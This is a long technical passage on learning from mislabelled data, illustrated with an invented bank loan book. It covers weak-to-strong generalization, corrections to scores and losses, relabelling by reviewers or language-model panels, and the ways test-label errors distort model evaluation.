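Part of this advantage could come from averaging many judges' opinions, so Kleinberg and colleagues also trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the actual judges. The researchers conclude that whatever makes judges depart from their usual pattern, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, is mostly noise. The comparison measures only the net effect of these departures, so some of what judges notice in court may still be useful.

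The predicted judge achieved only about half the improvement of the model trained on defendants' behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges give too little weight to facts such as a prior criminal record, and a model that copies their decisions makes the same mistake. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct.

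Experts' inconsistency can even help a model if the developer trains it on outcomes. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a company that trained a model to predict which applicants for software jobs would pass its interviews. Recruiters tended to reject applicants with unusual backgrounds, but not consistently, so the data included interview results for some of them. In a field experiment, applicants whom only the model selected were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than those whom both the model and the recruiters selected. Cowgill's theory also predicts that the model will preserve the recruiters' bias if they are too consistent, because the data will then contain too few of the people they wrongly reject.

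### Fewer false positives in hospital notes

In one study of hospital records, reviewers' labels contained many false positives, and the model removed most of them. Cheng, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracies of Training Labels and Machine Learning Models*, trained models to recognise delirium, a state of sudden confusion, in about 76,000 notes from US veterans' hospitals. Trained nurses labelled the notes, with one reviewer for each case. To create a test set, clinicians and data specialists spent several weeks agreeing on the right answers for 100 documents, of which 20 described delirium.

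The researchers used support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes.

| | Delirium found, out of 20 | False positives, out of 80 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' labels | 14 | 14 | 80% |
| Model with a straight boundary | 11 | 3 | 88% |
| Model with a curved boundary | 13 | 6 | 87% |

Both models were more accurate than the labels they learned from, but they missed more cases of delirium. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the hospital uses the predictions. In screening, missing three more patients could matter more than avoiding 11 false alarms, although the hospital could lower the model's cutoff to catch more cases. The test was also small, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of six to eight percentage points.

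Cheng and colleagues attribute the success to the large number of notes and to errors that were mostly random, since many different reviewers had worked on the notes. They tested this with simulated patients described by 100 features, changing up to 40% of the training labels either at random or systematically, based on ten of the features. When 20% or 40% of the labels were wrong, the models were often more accurate than their labels. They did worse with systematic errors than with random ones, and their accuracy in the systematic case began to fall slightly at the largest sample size, 40,000 cases, as they started to fit the errors.

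Accurate labels are hard for a model to beat. When 5% of the simulated labels were wrong, the models were less accurate than the labels, at between 80% and 90%, because the outcomes had a random component that no model could predict from the features. The labels in the invented loan book are also 95% accurate, because the bank recorded them after seeing whether borrowers paid. A model that scores applicants before they borrow has much less information, so it has little chance of being more accurate than those records, though it may well be more accurate than the officer who read the same application.

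### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the next move in human chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. The network gives each possible move a probability. If it picked moves at random according to those probabilities, it would blunder as often as people do. But if it nearly always picks the most probable move (low-temperature sampling), its choices are close to a majority vote among the players, which removes blunders that only a few of them would make.

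Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill denoising* in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from *skill selection*, in which the model follows whichever expert is good at the task, and *skill generalisation*, in which it combines different experts' knowledge to do something none of them could.

A student model may also start out knowing more than its teacher. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested this by training strong language models on the answers of weaker ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured the result as

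performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. On a harder task, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

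The kind of error mattered a great deal when Burns and colleagues compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. One set came from a teacher that used some of the student's own features, which made its mistakes easy to learn, and the student hardly improved on it. When the mistakes were random, the student did much better than its labels. In a further test, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero because the student could copy the answer. A bank could cause the same problem by leaving a loan officer's recommendation in the file it uses to train a model on that officer's decisions.

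Theorists have since tried to explain why a student does not just copy its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or training stops before it learns the teacher's errors. Oh, Song and Yun found in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) that when data are plentiful, a student corrects wrong labels early in training and can get worse if training continues.

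Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, express the gain as an inequality:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε.

The misfit is the average disagreement between student and teacher. The remainder, ε, is zero when the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced it, because the student then no longer has the quirks of its own teacher. Disagreeing with the teacher is therefore useful only if the student is close to that average.

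*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a formula for the error that remains. It applies to squared error and to students that fit their labels as closely as a fixed set of features allows. The student inherits all of the teacher's error that it can represent, filters out the rest, and adds the error it would make even with perfect labels. It is more accurate than the teacher if it filters out more error than it adds. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Copying the most accurate expert could therefore produce a worse model than copying a less accurate one.

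The gain can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found a setting in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. They also found settings with no improvement.

One practical method is to train the student only on the teacher's more reliable answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this with a separate model, trained on cases with known answers, that predicts when a weak language model is likely to be right. The paper reports that students trained this way perform almost as well as those trained on correct labels. But the separate model uses the teacher's internal activity, which a developer doesn't have for a loan officer. Credit models also usually lack the broad prior knowledge of a large language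 model, so Burns and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to what a bank should expect.

### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose loan officers estimate the default risk of market traders. They all overestimate it by 3 percentage points, because the same manual treats irregular income as a warning sign. Each officer's estimates also vary by about 6 points for unrelated reasons. If *s* is the shared error, σ the individual variation and *n* the number of officers, the typical error of their average is

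√(*s*² + σ²/*n*).

This is 6.7 points for one officer and 3.6 for nine. It never falls below 3, however many officers the bank adds. Giving some officers more weight doesn't help either, because an error shared by every estimate is also in any weighted average whose weights add up to 1.

Cronbach and Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, pointed out in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of those judges will also give it the wrong weight. Li and Cai prove that disagreements among teachers contain no information about the error the teachers share, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

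In the loan book example, a model could be more accurate than the records. Suppose the bank uses the 10,000 recorded labels to train a model that labels each loan from its complete payment history. If the 500 errors are random and the histories clearly separate good loans from bad, 95% of the labels on each kind of history are right. A model that gives each loan the more common label for its kind of history therefore corrects all 500 errors.

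Suppose instead that all 450 false defaults come from the manual that treats every interest holiday as a default. Every history with an interest holiday and full repayment then has the same wrong label. The model can still correct the 50 missed defaults if those errors are random, but it confidently labels all 450 good borrowers as defaulters because no similar case in the file has the right label.

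## Correcting the labels or the training

A bank that knows some of its recorded defaults are false can correct the labels, change how the model learns from them, or adjust the trained model's scores.

| Remedy | What the bank does | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Reviews files and corrects wrong labels | Better evidence than the original record | Reviewers' time |
| Remove | Deletes suspect cases from the training data | A way to tell wrong labels from unusual cases | Loss of correct but unusual cases |
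| Reweight | Makes suspect cases count for less | *a*, *b* and the recorded default rate for each kind of loan | Mistakes in any of these estimates |
| Correct the loss | Changes the penalty that training minimises | *a* and *b* | Less precise results from the same data |
| Correct the scores | Converts each score into an estimate of the true risk | *a* and *b* | The same loss of precision |

### Correcting the scores

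Correcting the scores takes the least work, because the bank can leave the model as it is. If errors are random, a model learns the risk *r* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* for borrowers whose true risk is *p*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

In the invented loan book, a score of 14% becomes (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 10%, which is the true risk.

The result depends heavily on *a*, and a bad estimate of *a* can distort the score as much as the label errors do. If the bank wrongly believes that *a* is 10%, the same score becomes (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 4.7%. The original score was 4 percentage points too high, and the "corrected" one is 5.3 points too low.

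The audit of the loan book put *a* between 4.3% and 5.6%. With *b* at 5%, a score of 14% therefore corrects to a risk between 9.4% and 10.7%, which is close enough for most purposes. The correction is less reliable for the safest borrowers. A borrower with a true risk of 2% scores 6.8%, and the corrected figure could be between 1.3% and 2.8%.

Some corrected scores may be negative. For example, a score of 4% becomes −1.1%, which the bank would have to replace with zero. Many negative scores suggest that the estimate of *a* is too high or that the errors are not random. The formula also assumes that scores match the recorded default rates, so it cannot correct a model that has memorised individual loans.

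If the bank only needs a yes or no, it can move the cutoff instead of correcting the scores. A cutoff of 50% needs no change when *a* and *b* are equal, but *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) points out that the cutoff does need to change when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. A bank that wants to refuse applicants with a true risk above 15% should set the cutoff for uncorrected scores at 18.5%.

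### Correcting the loss

The bank can also correct for the wrong labels during training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to do this with almost any loss function in *Learning with Noisy Labels*.

Suppose the model makes a prediction about a loan. Let *D* be the penalty if the loan truly defaulted and *G* the penalty if the borrower truly repaid. The true label is missing, so training needs two substitutes: *D*′ for loans recorded as defaults and *G*′ for loans recorded as repaid. They should equal the right penalty on average:

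(1 − *b*)*D*′ + *bG*′ = *D* for a true default, and

*aD*′ + (1 − *a*)*G*′ = *G* for a good loan.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − *a* and the second by *b*, then subtracting, eliminates *G*′. The same approach eliminates *D*′, and the solutions are

*D*′ = [(1 − *a*)*D* − *bG*] / (1 − *a* − *b*) and

*G*′ = [(1 − *b*)*G* − *aD*] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

With the loan book's error rates, *D*′ is 1.056*D* − 0.056*G*. Each loan counts 1.056 times under its recorded label, whether default or repaid, and minus 0.056 times under the other label.

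The negative weights deduct for false records. Suppose the bank made 1,000 similar loans with a true default risk of 10%, and recorded 140 as defaults and 860 as repaid. The recorded defaults add 147.8 to the weighted count of defaults and the loans recorded as repaid subtract 47.8, which leaves the correct total of 100. Good loans produce false defaults at a known rate, so a large number of repaid loans implies that some of the recorded defaults are false.

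This correction makes the results less precise, because each label changes the count by 1.11 instead of 1, which magnifies chance variation in the records. To estimate a default rate of 10% as precisely as with perfect labels, the bank would need about 65% more loans. If *a* and *b* were both 30%, it would need almost 16 times as many. Correcting the scores reduces precision in the same way, because that formula also divides by 1 − *a* − *b*. *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* (2019) tested the corrected loss on labels with a natural order, such as ratings. The corrected loss matched training on clean labels on one very large dataset, and the researchers took this as a sign that the method needs comparatively many cases.

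Negative weights are also risky in a flexible model. If the model gives a recorded default a score of *q*, the corrected log loss is

−1.056 ln *q* + 0.056 ln(1 − *q*).

As *q* approaches 100%, the second term falls without limit, so training rewards a model for memorising the recorded label with complete confidence. The proof by Natarajan and colleagues avoids this by assuming a bounded loss. In practice, a developer can cap the scores or use a simple model. With logistic regression, the corrected log loss remains convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss used in support vector machines does not generally remain convex after correction.

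### Weights that stay positive

*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) avoids negative weights by multiplying the ordinary penalty for each case by the true probability of its label divided by the recorded probability. Among loans with a true default risk of 10% and a recorded rate of 14%, a recorded default gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.14, or 0.71, and a loan recorded as repaid gets 0.90 / 0.86, or 1.05. Among loans with a true risk of 2%, a recorded default gets a weight of only 0.29, because most of the recorded defaults in that group are false.

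The developer must know the recorded default rate for each kind of loan before calculating these weights. Liu and Tao found that estimating it with an ordinary probability model, such as logistic regression, did not work well. A bank that already has accurate estimates could correct them with the score formula instead of reweighting. Reweighting is more useful when the bank wants to train a second model, perhaps a simpler one that its staff can explain.

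Zhang and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* from the records under strong assumptions and divide each case between the two labels. Their algorithm calculates the chance that each loan truly defaulted, refits a weighted logistic regression, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Among loans with a 10% risk, a recorded default would count as 68% of a default and 32% of a good loan.

### One pair of rates and ten branches

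All these corrections can fail badly if the errors are systematic. In the earlier example, *a* is 50% at the branch that credits payments late and zero at the other nine. The bank misses 5% of defaults at every branch. A developer who knows only the overall rates would use 5% for both *a* and *b*.

| Borrower with a true risk of 10% | Learned risk | Corrected with overall rates | Corrected with the branch's own rates |
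|---|---|---|---|
| At the branch that credits payments late | 54.5% | 55% | 10% |
| At any other branch | 9.5% | 5% | 10% |

The overall correction barely changes the scores at the faulty branch and makes nearly correct scores elsewhere much too low. Natarajan and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, which is not true in this example.

Separate rates for each branch solve the problem in principle. But with half of the good loans marked as defaults, the faulty branch's 1,000 loans give about as precise an estimate of its default rate as 74 correctly labelled loans would. If the audit's estimate of *a* for that branch were 52% instead of 50%, the corrected risk would be 5.8% instead of 10%.

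The bank may do better to leave this branch out of the training data. That would remove a tenth of the loans in the data but little usable information. If the branch's customers resemble those elsewhere, leaving them out does not distort the model, because the bank removes good and bad loans alike.

### Removing suspect labels

Removing individual suspect cases is riskier, because the choice of which to remove depends on the label. Among 1,000 borrowers with a true risk of 2%, the loan book shows 68 defaults, of which 49 are false and 19 are real. All 68 look suspicious because these borrowers seem so safe. If the developer deletes them all, the model's estimate of the default risk for such borrowers falls from 6.8% to zero, although the true risk is 2%.

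Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, tested removing suspected mislabeled examples from records of 870,514 apps. An app was labeled "removed" if it disappeared from the store between two observations, and "stable" if it was still there. The researchers wanted to predict which apps break Google's rules, but some developers withdraw their own apps, and some spam apps stay in the store because Google has not caught them yet.

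They used three detectors. The first flags an app if it is unusual among apps with the same label. The second flags an app if most of its nearest neighbours have the opposite label, and the third flags it if a logistic regression trained on other apps predicts the opposite label. The researchers deleted the flagged apps from a training set of 609,359 apps, retrained the model and measured its AUC on test apps whose labels they had not cleaned. Without deletions, the AUC was 0.7927.

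| Apps deleted | Number deleted | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | −0.0003 |
| Unusual for their label | 30,430 | −0.0018 |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | −0.0048 |
| Logistic regression disagrees | 185,451 | −0.0232 |
| Flagged by at least one detector | 275,254 | −0.0228 |

None of the deletions improved the model. In a separate test, reversing the labels of the apps that all three detectors flagged lowered the AUC by 0.0006.

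Dobles Montalvan and colleagues suggest three reasons. The smallest set was under 1% of the data, too little to affect the overall result much. The larger sets included difficult cases that the model needed in order to separate the two classes. The test labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a better model could be scored as wrong on cases it got right. The researchers did no significance tests, and a change of 0.0003 could easily be chance.

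They also trained a model only on suspects that all three detectors had flagged. It ranked the test apps almost backwards, with an AUC of 0.25, and they took this as evidence that the labels were systematically inconsistent. But two of the detectors flag apps whose labels contradict the usual pattern, so a model trained on those apps would tend to rank backwards even if every label were correct.

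Evidence from malware scanners is more convincing because it does not come from the store's labels. Apps flagged by all three detectors were only 0.43 times as common as expected among the removals that the scanners confirmed most firmly. The detectors may therefore have found real errors, even though deleting those errors didn't help.

### Sending files back to reviewers

Relabelling keeps the difficult cases and can correct both random and systematic errors. It also takes less work when positive cases are rare. In the loan book, reviewers who read all 1,400 recorded defaults would cover 14% of the files and 90% of the errors. If they got every file right, *a* would fall to zero, and the model would learn a risk of 9.5% for borrowers whose true risk is 10%.

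The reviewers don't have to be perfect. If they misjudged 5% of the 1,400 files, they would leave 70 wrong labels. With the 50 missed defaults they never reviewed, the book would contain 120 errors instead of 500.

A second reading will not correct a shared error, however, if the reviewers follow the same manual as the original officers.

### Learning how reliable each expert is

When the file shows who decided each case, a developer can give less weight to unreliable experts. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this while training a language model to choose among fixed answers. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

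chance of a label = β · (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / *K*.

Here *K* is the number of possible labels and β is the expert's reliability, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model and each expert's β together. If an expert's labels fit no pattern the model can learn, that expert's β falls towards zero and those labels have little further effect.

With two labels and a β of 0.9, the formula becomes 0.9*p* + 0.05, which is what a model learns from the loan book. For yes-or-no labels, REALM therefore estimates a separate error rate for each expert but assumes that *a* and *b* are equal, so it cannot accurately describe an officer who records many false defaults but never misses a real one.

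Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on text labelled by crowd workers. For each dataset, they combined the workers who agreed most often with the correct labels and those who agreed least. On three datasets whose workers varied in accuracy, REALM was the most accurate method in all 12 comparisons, beating the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In one test on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% with only one label per comment. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, it made no real difference. A bank should expect less than the largest gains unless its officers vary in accuracy as much as these workers did.

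REALM does not need several opinions on each case, which is an advantage for institutions. It can also do better than voting when most experts are unreliable. In simulations with one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, training on labels combined by the Dawid–Skene method gave accuracies of 19% to 35%, while REALM reached 39% to 65%. The language model's prior knowledge probably helped it recognise the reliable annotator, and a credit model usually has no such knowledge.

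REALM's reliability estimates are weakest for yes-or-no questions, the usual kind in lending. In one two-answer test, an annotator who was right 90% of the time got a reliability estimate (β) of only 0.28. REALM also gives each expert a single reliability value, so it cannot represent an officer who judges salaried workers well and market traders badly. Predictable errors were the hardest to handle in the simulations with one reliable annotator. For the medium-sized model, the average gain over ordinary training was 10.5 points with random errors and 5.1 with predictable ones.

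### Training without known error rates

*Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither error rates nor experts' names. For each case, it calculates a margin, which is the model's probability for the recorded label minus its highest probability for any other label. Wrong labels tend to have small or negative margins. In each batch of training cases, the method sets a threshold to separate those with the lowest margins, for example the lowest 15%. It then adds a term to the training loss that gives most of its weight to cases above the threshold. A version for yes-or-no labels uses a separate threshold for each label.

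The researchers tested that version on census data, with 20% of the training labels flipped at random and the test labels left clean. Across four ordinary training methods, it raised AUC by an average of 0.049 and accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The share of negative cases wrongly classified as positive fell by 14.3 points, while the share of positive cases missed rose by 1.8 points.

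These are substantial improvements, but the method still relies on the model giving wrong labels a low probability. Like confident learning, it would miss the false defaults at the branch that credits payments late. Its theoretical guarantee applies to any pattern of label error, but the bound includes the average gap between recorded and true labels, which more training data does not reduce. A genuine default by a safe borrower also has a low margin, so a bank using this method should check whether the resulting scores understate risk.

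### Relabelling with a panel of language models

Language models can review files much faster than people can. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025), a paper by two Google researchers, describes a panel of three language-model agents that vote on whether a label is wrong. The researchers tested the panel on 1,000 products from an online shop, half of them in the wrong category. It found 98% of the errors and raised no false alarms.

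However, the algorithm takes the true category as an input. It measures the distance between the recorded and true categories in the shop's category tree and gives the result to one of the agents. If the distance is above zero and that agent votes "error", its vote overrides the other two. The near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well the panel would do on files whose true labels are unknown.

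Without the distance, the panel found 45% of the errors, and 85% of its flags were correct. A single language model found 38%, and 66% of its flags were correct. Even these results may be too favourable, because the paper's formulas list the true category among the inputs to both versions.

The test also contained far more errors than most real files. The panel's results without the distance imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the correct labels. At the same rates, it would find 225 of the loan book's 500 wrong labels but also flag about 750 correct ones. If the bank reversed every flagged label, the number of errors would roughly double, to about 1,030. Sending the flagged files to human reviewers would be safer, but only 23% of the flagged labels would be wrong. Reviewers would find errors faster by reading the recorded defaults, 32% of which are false.

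The wording of the instructions had a large effect. With neutral prompts, the agents tended to accept the existing label and found no errors, so the researchers told them to be sceptical. A bank could instead hide the recorded label and ask the model to decide from the evidence, as in a blind audit. The panel used Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models would probably read the files better, but they would still need evidence that could show the record to be wrong.

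### What independent evidence does each relabeller have?

| Relabeller | Evidence other than the recorded label | Errors it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with the borrower's bank statement | The dates on which payments left the account | Disputes over what counts as a default |
| Reviewer with only the bank's file | The contract and the bank's ledger | Mistakes in the ledger |
| Statistical detector | The labels of similar loans | Mistakes common to similar loans |
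| REALM | Other experts' labels and the model's prior knowledge | Mistakes most experts share |
| Language-model panel | The text of the file and general knowledge | Mistakes that only missing documents would reveal |

A language model with the borrower's bank statement could have better evidence than a human reviewer without it. But several agents that read the same incomplete file may all make the same mistake. Before letting any relabeller change records automatically, the bank should test it on a random sample of audited files and count both the errors it corrects and the correct labels it makes wrong.

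### Choosing a remedy

A bank that cannot afford an audit can train on the records as they are and use the model to rank borrowers, but it should not guess *a* and *b* or treat the scores as true risks. Robust training or REALM may improve the ranking, but the bank would need some verified cases to find out.

If the bank can review several hundred files and the errors appear random, it should correct the scores using the error rates from the audit. This is simpler than changing the loss and just as effective when the model's scores match the recorded rates. If the bank can review all 1,400 recorded defaults and has good evidence for judging them, relabelling them is better, because the result no longer depends on an estimate of *a* or on the errors being random.

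If the audit shows that errors are concentrated in one place, the bank should use its remaining reviews there. At the branch that credits payments late, the bank could correct all 450 false defaults by reviewing 545 recorded ones. If it can't review that many, it can leave the whole branch out of training, as long as similar customers borrow at other branches.

When a whole department makes the same error, correcting it may take few reviews once someone outside the department has identified it. For example, if the manual wrongly treats interest holidays as defaults, the bank can search its database for borrowers who had an interest holiday and repaid in full, check a sample against bank statements, and correct the remaining labels with one rule.

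## Testing the model when the test labels are wrong too

Developers usually test a model on held-out cases, which it did not see in training and so cannot have memorised. If the labels of those cases contain errors, a better model can get a worse result.

Suppose a bank trains two models on older loans and tests them on the invented loan book, which has 1,000 true defaults. The bank's records list 1,400 defaults, but 450 of those are false, and the records omit 50 true ones. The first model labels every loan correctly. The second labels every loan as the records do, including the errors.

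| | Perfect model | Model that repeats the records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured against the records | 95% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| Share of recorded defaults found | 68% | 100% |
| Share of true defaults found | 100% | 95% |
| Share of flags that match a recorded default | 95% | 100% |
| Share of flags that are true defaults | 100% | 68% |

The perfect model seems to miss almost a third of the defaults because it does not flag the 450 good loans that the bank recorded as defaults. A developer who trusted the test would choose the second model, even though 32% of its flags are false.

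The perfect model could also exceed a limit on false alarms. It flags 50 of the 8,600 loans recorded as repaid, or 0.6%, so a bank that allowed at most 0.5% would reject it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models tuned to such a limit become too cautious when developers ignore label errors.

A model can repeat errors on loans it has never seen only if the errors follow a pattern, such as a manual that treats every interest holiday as a default. If *a* and *b* are both 5% and the errors are random, a model with a true accuracy of *A* has an expected measured accuracy of 0.05 + 0.9*A*, so the more accurate of two models still scores higher, given enough test cases. When *a* and *b* differ, even random errors can make the less accurate model score higher, because a model's mistakes on good and bad loans affect its measured accuracy by different amounts.

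### Correcting the measured results

Suppose a more realistic model flags 1,000 loans in the loan book, and 800 of them truly defaulted. Its precision and sensitivity (recall) are both 80%.

If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the records, the bank will have recorded 95% of those 800 loans as defaults, along with 5% of the 200 false alarms. That makes 770 loans, so the measured precision is 77%. The measured sensitivity is 770 out of 1,400, or 55%.

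A bank that knows *a* and *b* can correct these figures with the formula it would use to correct scores:

true precision = (measured precision − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Here the formula gives (0.77 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 80%, so about 800 of the 1,000 flags are right. The same formula corrects the recorded default rate of 14% to a true rate of 10%, or 1,000 defaults, so the sensitivity is also 80%.

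The correction needs a good estimate of *b*. The audit of the loan book put *b* between 0.5% and 14%, and across that range the corrected precision runs from 76% to 89%.

It also requires the model's errors to be independent of the errors in the records among loans with the same true label. If the label errors are random, a model that uses only the loans' features can't predict them. But if an office's errors follow a pattern, a model trained on its records will learn the pattern and repeat it on the test loans.

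The next table keeps the model's true performance the same and varies how many of its 200 false alarms the bank also wrongly recorded as defaults.

| Shared false defaults | Measured accuracy | Measured precision | Corrected precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 91.4% | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 93.2% | 86% | 90% | 80% |
| 200 | 95.2% | 96% | 101% | 80% |

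The true accuracy is 96% in every row. In the last row, the measured accuracy is higher than the perfect model's 95%. The corrected precision of 101% is impossible, so the bank can at least tell that an assumption is wrong. With 100 shared errors, the bank can't tell this from the corrected precision, because 90% is believable.

### Testing on adjudicated cases

The bank can avoid these assumptions by testing the model on loans whose labels it has checked. The 800 audited loans would work, as long as the bank has not used them for training or calibration and weights the results to correct for the oversampled defaults.

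The bank should choose the test loans without using any model's output, so that it can reuse the same set for later models without favoring any of them. Reviewers should not see the model's output either, for the same reason they should not see the recorded label.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how much adjudication can change test labels for photographs of the retina from people with diabetes. Three retina specialists graded each photograph separately, then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. By consensus, 210 of the 1,813 test photographs showed moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the separate grades missed 25 of these (11.9%) and produced 10 false positives.

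The researchers then compared an older model with an improved one. The improvement raised AUC from 0.952 to 0.986 when measured against the majority vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 when measured against the consensus grades. The majority-vote labels, which were less accurate, had made the older model look better than it was.

Krause and colleagues also used 3,737 adjudicated photographs to choose the model's settings, which took far less work than adjudicating the 1.7 million photographs in the training set. Pickler and colleagues deliberately tuned their models on labels that contained errors, because developers usually have no better labels.

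The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so any mistake that all three made stayed in the consensus grades.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

A bank could save time by checking only the loans on which the model and the records disagree, but this would bias the result. For the model that shares 100 false defaults with the records, the loan book divides as follows.

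| Model | Record | Loans | True defaults | Good loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Default | 860 | 760 | 100 |
| Flagged | Repaid | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged | Default | 540 | 190 | 350 |
| Not flagged | Repaid | 8,460 | 10 | 8,450 |

Suppose reviewers check the 680 loans in the two middle rows and judge every one correctly. They find 390 wrong labels, and each correction turns an apparent mistake by the model into a correct answer. The measured precision rises from 86% to 90%, further from the true 80%. The measured accuracy rises from 93.2% to 97.1%, above the true 96%. Both figures are too high because the reviewers didn't check the other two rows, which contain the 110 loans that the model and the records both get wrong.

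*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives an example of how correcting test labels can change a model's score. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that developers use to test image classifiers, and ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that a strong classifier repeatedly got wrong. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and 32% of those images have no correct label. When Guo counted an answer as right if it matched either an original or a corrected label, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. This scoring has the same effect as reviewing only the model's misses, because it can turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse.

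Guo then accepted only labels for objects that human annotators had found in the image. On a slightly smaller set of images, the same model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The corrections turned 26% of its original mistakes into correct answers, but turned 13% of its original correct answers into mistakes.

Reviewing only suspect cases also understates the number of errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Crowd workers judged 2,916 of these, about 6% of the set, to be mislabelled. Experts then checked a sample of the unflagged images and found problems with 16% of the labels, which implies a total of about 20% across the set.

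Extra review of disagreements is still worthwhile because the bank will find wrong labels fastest there. But the bank also has to sample the other rows and weight each row by its size. Checking 200 of the 860 loans in the first row would reveal about 23 false defaults and put the model's precision at 80%, give or take four points. Even if a sample of 400 of the 8,460 loans in the last row contained no missed defaults, the model's sensitivity could still be as low as about 75%.

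If the bank only needs to choose between two models, it can review only the loans on which the two disagree, since the other loans cannot change the difference in accuracy. The perfect model and the model that repeats the records disagree on 500 loans. If the bank correctly reviewed a random sample of 20 of them, it would find the perfect model right on all 20.

Re-checking only flagged cases can expose false positives but not missed cases. Amsterdam re-investigated flagged welfare applications in this way, as a later section describes.

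### Results by group

A single figure for the whole book can hide a failure in one group. Suppose again that all 450 false defaults come from one of ten equal branches, the one that credits payments late. A model that repeats the records flags 545 loans there, of which 95 truly defaulted, so its precision is 17% at that branch and 100% at the other nine. Measured against the records, its precision is 100% at every branch, so breaking down the results by branch reveals the failure only if the labels have been checked.

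The audit sample may be too small for this. Only about 27 of its 400 recorded defaults would come from each of the other nine branches. With 27 flagged loans, an estimated precision of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The bank needs extra randomly chosen cases from any group it wants to judge separately.

### Do test errors change which model wins?

Errors in test labels do not always change the ranking of models. Northcutt and colleagues found label errors in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets, at an average rate of at least 3.3%. When they corrected or removed the errors they had found, model rankings on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 image benchmarks stayed largely the same.

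The ranking of 34 models changed when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at the ImageNet images whose wrong labels they could correct. Switching from the original labels to the corrected ones moved the large network NASNet from first to 29th and the small network ResNet-18 from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at learning the patterns in the label errors. They estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected benchmark if the share of these mislabeled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

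The way they selected the images probably exaggerates this reversal. An image entered the group only if confident learning, based on a ResNet-50 model, suggested a different label and reviewers agreed. That favors models similar to ResNet-50, such as ResNet-18.

Later work on ImageNet has also found only modest changes in ranking. Under Guo's stricter scoring of ImageNet-Hard, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. This is lower than the 20% implied by the 2021 study, which also counted images where the original label was only one of several correct answers.

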